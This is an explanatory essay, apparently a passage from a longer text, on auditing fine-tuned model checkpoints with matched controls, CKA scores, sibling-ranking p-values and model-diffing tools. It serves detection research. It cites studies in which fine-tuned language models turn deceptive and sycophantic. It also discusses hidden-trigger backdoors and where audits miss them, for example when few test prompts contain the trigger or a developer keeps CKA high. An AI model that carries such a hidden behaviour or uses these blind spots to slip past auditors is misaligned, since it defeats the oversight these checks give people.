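Other edits in the same study could serve as controls too. When the researchers subtracted the task vector for putting a bowl on a plate, the policy failed at all ten tasks. If CKA on drawer inputs stayed near 0.89 after that edit, a high score would be compatible with complete failure. They also subtracted a random vector of the same size as the drawer vector, which reduced success at the drawer only to 75%, so the direction of the edit matters for behaviour. We don't know whether it matters for the representation, because they did not compute CKA for the random edit.

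### Can the robot relearn the skill?

If the edit had erased the skill, relearning it should take about as long as learning it for the first time. Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three checkpoints on the drawer task. The table shows the checkpoints' success rates over 20 trials.

| Starting checkpoint | 0 steps | 250 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
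| Base model, never trained on the drawer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% | 80% |
| Edited policy | 0% | 85% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Original policy | 100% | 100% | 85% | 100% | 95% |

The edited policy had a clear advantage at 250 steps, but the advantage had disappeared by 500. The 20 trials are enough to show that these two checkpoints differed at 250 steps. But the researchers trained only once from each starting point, so we can't tell how much the timing would vary between runs.

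The base model is also a poorly matched control, because it predates the task training, while the edited policy came from a checkpoint trained on ten tasks. The edited policy may have learned faster because it could already move this arm around this cabinet. Here too, the policy trained on the other nine tasks would be a fairer comparison. If that policy took much longer than the edited one to learn the drawer task, that would be good evidence that the edit had left something specific to the drawer in place.

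Wang and colleagues also point out that adding the task vector back restores the original weights exactly at 32-bit precision. Any subtraction can be reversed this way, however much damage it does, so exact restoration is not evidence that the edited policy still contains the skill.

The relearning test is more informative than CKA because it tests whether the skill can return quickly, while CKA measures how similar the activations are. The result fits the masking explanation, but Wang and colleagues rightly do not treat it as proof.

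### Fine-tunes that differ in one factor

The robot audit lacked a matched control for its CKA score. A study of emergent misalignment shows how to build one. Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause this, producing 104 fine-tunes.

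Twelve of the datasets also have control models, trained on the same prompts with the same settings and seed, but with aligned answers. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice has a counterpart trained on good answers to the same medical questions. Because the two models share a domain and prompt format, neither the domain nor the format can explain a difference between them.

They measured how often each model showed eight kinds of bad behaviour, before and after fine-tuning. Each score is the change in that rate divided by the largest increase possible. If a model deceived in 60% of its answers before training and 80% afterwards, the score would be 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A negative score means the model improved. The controls' scores were near zero overall. The table gives average scores for four of the behaviours, taken from fine-tunes and controls with similar changes in capability.

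| Behaviour | Misaligned answers | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |

The controls became less deceptive than the original models, so the effect is larger when measured against the control (0.543) than against the original model (0.429).

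Domingues and colleagues tried only one seed, so they cannot rule out training randomness as an explanation for the gap. They argue that they can, because a fine-tune and its control share a seed. Sharing a seed removes one difference between the two, but the gap could still be larger or smaller with another seed.

The benchmark measures behaviour, but an auditor could apply the same design to representations by using CKA to compare the original model with each misaligned fine-tune and with that fine-tune's control. If the misaligned fine-tune had the lower CKA in all 12 pairs for one model, the chance of this without a real effect would be 1/2¹² = 1/4,096, assuming that the pairs are independent and that either member of a pair is equally likely to have the lower score.

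Even that result would need careful interpretation, because misaligned answers might lower CKA simply by being unfamiliar to the original model. Good medical advice is probably close to what that model would have written, so training on it may change the weights less. A further control could use harmless answers to which the original model assigns as low a probability as the misaligned ones, such as answers written in an odd style.

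### How much of the drift comes from any further training?

Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, compared representations against a matched control. They trained the language model Llama-3-8B further on sentences in which a related word replaced one of the original words. The control models were trained on repeats of the original sentences instead, to match the number of examples. The table shows the final layer's CKA with the original Llama-3-8B, averaged over four collections of text. These results cover replacements by broader terms, such as "professional" for "coach".

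| Words replaced | Control (no replacement) | Replacements from a language model | Replacements from a dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 0.821 | 0.805 | 0.763 |
| Verbs | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.817 |
| Adjectives | 0.799 | 0.789 | 0.783 |
| All three | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.728 |
| Average | 0.796 | 0.786 | 0.773 |

In the control models, which were trained further on only the original sentences, CKA fell from 1 to 0.796. That is about 90% of the drop to 0.773 in the models trained on the new words. Without the control, the whole drop could have been attributed to the new words.

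The control also changes which replacement seems to matter most. Iyer and Shani conclude that replacing all three kinds of word changes the representation most, because those models have the lowest CKA. But the controls for those models also have the lowest CKA of any controls, even though no words were replaced. Relative to their controls, replacing all three kinds lowered CKA by 0.017 or 0.032, depending on the source of the new words. Replacing only nouns lowered it by 0.016 or, when the new nouns came from the dictionary, by 0.058, which is the largest effect.

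These differences are small, and the study has only one model for each combination of conditions, 96 in all. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of a 0.02 or even 0.05 difference comes from chance in training. The controls also had fewer distinct sentences, so the text differs in variety as well as in word choice.

A matched control can also show that a method detects the wrong thing. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tests whether the update between two checkpoints reveals harmful fine-tuning. In its matched control, the prompts, the harmless examples, their order, the seed and the settings are the same, and the only difference is whether the model learns to comply with harmful requests or to refuse them.

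The paper's own score, TRACE, had an AUROC of 0.998 against the matched refusal models even when only 5% of the training had the harmful objective. An older method, WeightWatch-SVD, reached 0.66 on unrelated datasets, including code and mathematics, but only 0.57 in the matched setting (chance is 0.5). It may therefore have been partly detecting the topics of the unrelated datasets.

### Ranking a checkpoint among its siblings

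A single matched control shows how far one comparable model drifts, but not how much such drift varies. For a p-value, an auditor needs several siblings of the audited checkpoint, meaning other fine-tunes of the same original model. Suppose a developer says that a checkpoint has had only harmless fine-tuning. The auditor could test this as follows:

1. Fine-tune the original model on 19 harmless datasets, with the same settings and number of steps as the audited checkpoint.
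2. Choose one layer and one set of inputs before looking at any scores.
3. Compute debiased CKA between the original and each of the 20 fine-tuned checkpoints.
4. Rank the 20 scores from lowest to highest. The p-value is the audited checkpoint's rank divided by 20.

If the 19 siblings score between 0.84 and 0.95 and the audited checkpoint scores 0.81, the checkpoint has the lowest of the 20 scores. The p-value is then 1/20, or 0.05, the lowest possible with 19 siblings. If two siblings score below 0.81, the p-value is 3/20, or 0.15. A score of 0.81 would be unremarkable if the siblings scored between 0.70 and 0.90.

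A minimum p-value of 0.01 would require 99 siblings. An auditor who also considers an unusually high CKA suspicious has to double the p-value, so reaching 0.05 would take 39 siblings.

Producing the siblings can take little compute. Iyer and Shani needed about 13 minutes on five graphics cards for each of their further-trained eight-billion-parameter models. At that rate, 19 siblings would take about 21 card-hours. Producing siblings of a model that was trained for a long time would take much more.

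This test also requires exchangeability, which fails if the audited checkpoint had twice as many training steps as its siblings, since it would probably drift further even on harmless data. The choice of siblings also determines what a low score means:

| How the siblings vary | What an unusually low CKA supports |
|---|---|
| Same data, different seeds | The audited checkpoint did not follow the stated recipe |
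| Different harmless datasets | Its training changed this layer more than ordinary data would |
| Same prompts, different harmless answers | Its answers changed this layer more than harmless answers to the same prompts would |

A low rank does not show that the training was harmful, because a large, harmless dataset in an unfamiliar language might change the model more than any of the siblings' datasets did. Even if the assumptions hold, one in 20 harmless checkpoints will rank lowest by chance, so an auditor who tests 100 harmless checkpoints should expect about five false alarms.

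### Power and the choice of inputs

The test can easily miss a real difference. Suppose the siblings' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, and checkpoints with the hidden training have the same spread but a lower average. The chance that such a checkpoint ranks lowest among the 20 is then:

| Difference in average CKA | Chance of ranking lowest |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 23% |
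| 0.04 | 56% |
| 0.06 | 85% |

More siblings would not help much. With a difference of 0.04, a test at the 5% level would detect the hidden training only 64% of the time, even with unlimited siblings. Finding inputs on which the difference is larger would help more.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to behave differently when a prompt contains a secret phrase, and that its activations change completely for those prompts but not for others. If 10 of 1,000 test prompts contain the phrase, about 0.99² = 98% of the squared norm of the Gram matrix stays the same, so debiased CKA is still about 0.98. If half of the prompts contain it, CKA drops to about 0.25. And if none do, the score stays at 1. (This assumes that the new activations are about as large as the old ones.)

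An auditor rarely knows the secret phrase, but they often know which skill or topic the training was supposed to affect. They can compare the change on inputs involving that skill or topic with the change on other inputs. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison to predict which robot skills they could suppress. They subtracted a small part of a skill's task vector and measured how far the last hidden layer's activations moved on inputs from that skill. They then divided this distance by the average distance on inputs from the other skills.

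The ratio for the drawer task was 1.21, meaning that task's inputs moved about a fifth further than the others. Across the ten tasks, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well suppression worked. But on another set of tasks, the only skill that could be fully suppressed had the lowest ratio. An auditor therefore can't apply a threshold from one set of tasks to another.

Inputs from the training topic are less suitable for finding side effects, because a model fine-tuned on insecure code, for example, will change how it represents code. Domingues and colleagues therefore removed every test item that shared a topic with the training data, and ignored any behaviour with fewer than 100 items left. An audit of representations can apply the same rule. Wang and colleagues computed CKA only on drawer inputs, so their scores can't measure side effects on the other nine tasks, although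 suppressing a skill often damaged some of them.

### Choosing layers

If an auditor searches 32 layers for the lowest CKA instead of fixing the layer in advance, they have to run the same search for every sibling and rank the 20 minima. The procedure is the same when calibrating a maximum over layers.

Some layers may also usually change more than others. In Griffiths and Musolesi's models, the early layers stayed stable while the deeper ones drifted furthest. A search for the lowest CKA would therefore almost always pick a deep layer and could miss an unusual change in an early one. To avoid this, the auditor can first take each layer's CKA values, subtract their average over all 20 checkpoints, and divide by their standard deviation. The average must include the audited checkpoint so that the calculation treats all 20 alike.

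### When the test finds nothing

A large p-value does not show that the audited checkpoint is harmless or internally the same as its siblings. The test may lack power, the inputs may not trigger the change, or CKA may be insensitive to it, as it was to all but the most extreme deletions that Ding and colleagues made in BERT.

The auditor can check whether the test would detect a problem by training several more checkpoints with the kind of change they are worried about and running the test on each. If the test misses most of these changes, a negative result for the audited checkpoint is weak evidence that it has no such change. If the test detects the change in all of 20 independently trained examples, its detection rate for such changes is probably above 86%, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. This estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of change, or to a developer who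 deliberately keeps CKA high.

A claim that two checkpoints are practically the same needs a different test. The auditor has to state in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the real difference is smaller. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the chosen score, layers and inputs.

### Finding out what changed

CKA can show that a layer changed an unusual amount, but not what changed in it. Researchers have developed methods for identifying what changed, called model diffing. One of these methods, the crosscoder, is related to the sparse autoencoder. It learns a single dictionary of features from the activations of both checkpoints, with separate weights for reconstructing each checkpoint's activations. Researchers count a feature as exclusive to the fine-tuned model if its weights are large for that model and small for the original.

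Such features need a null model too. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that apparent differences between checkpoints can come partly from how researchers trained the dictionary. It describes an artificial example in which the shared and exclusive factors were known. A difference in feature density like the one seen in real models appeared with 1,024 dictionary features for 700 factors, but not with 4,096 for 450.

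An auditor could check for this by running the same method on harmless siblings. If the audited checkpoint has 120 exclusive features and the siblings have between 100 and 130, the number alone is not evidence of anything unusual. The individual features might still be worth testing with interventions.

The choice of text can also create false differences, because a feature may appear only when the model processes the fine-tuning data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of the data from the effect of fine-tuning. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the original model, then continue its training in stages: on the original model with the fine-tuning data, on the fine-tuned model with the original data, and on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. A feature that changes when only the data change is weak evidence that fine-tuning altered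 the model.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) claims that its version of the crosscoder finds the effects of fine-tuning without false positives. It reports stress tests in which a clear separation appeared only when the models really differed. But its comparison with other methods counts missed discoveries rather than false positives. A method fails when it finds no feature that an intervention can confirm, so a method that found one real feature and fifty spurious ones would pass. Counting the features that a method reports for harmless siblings would measure false positives more directly.

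Some methods use ordinary prompts as their null instead of ordinary checkpoints. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes one, Watch the Weights, which finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's weights. It then flags any prompt whose activations line up with one of these directions much more closely than the activations from a set of harmless prompts do. This can help an auditor find prompts that trigger a hidden change, but it can't show that the fine-tuning was unusual, because harmless fine-tuning also changes the weights in some directions, and some prompts will line up with those too.
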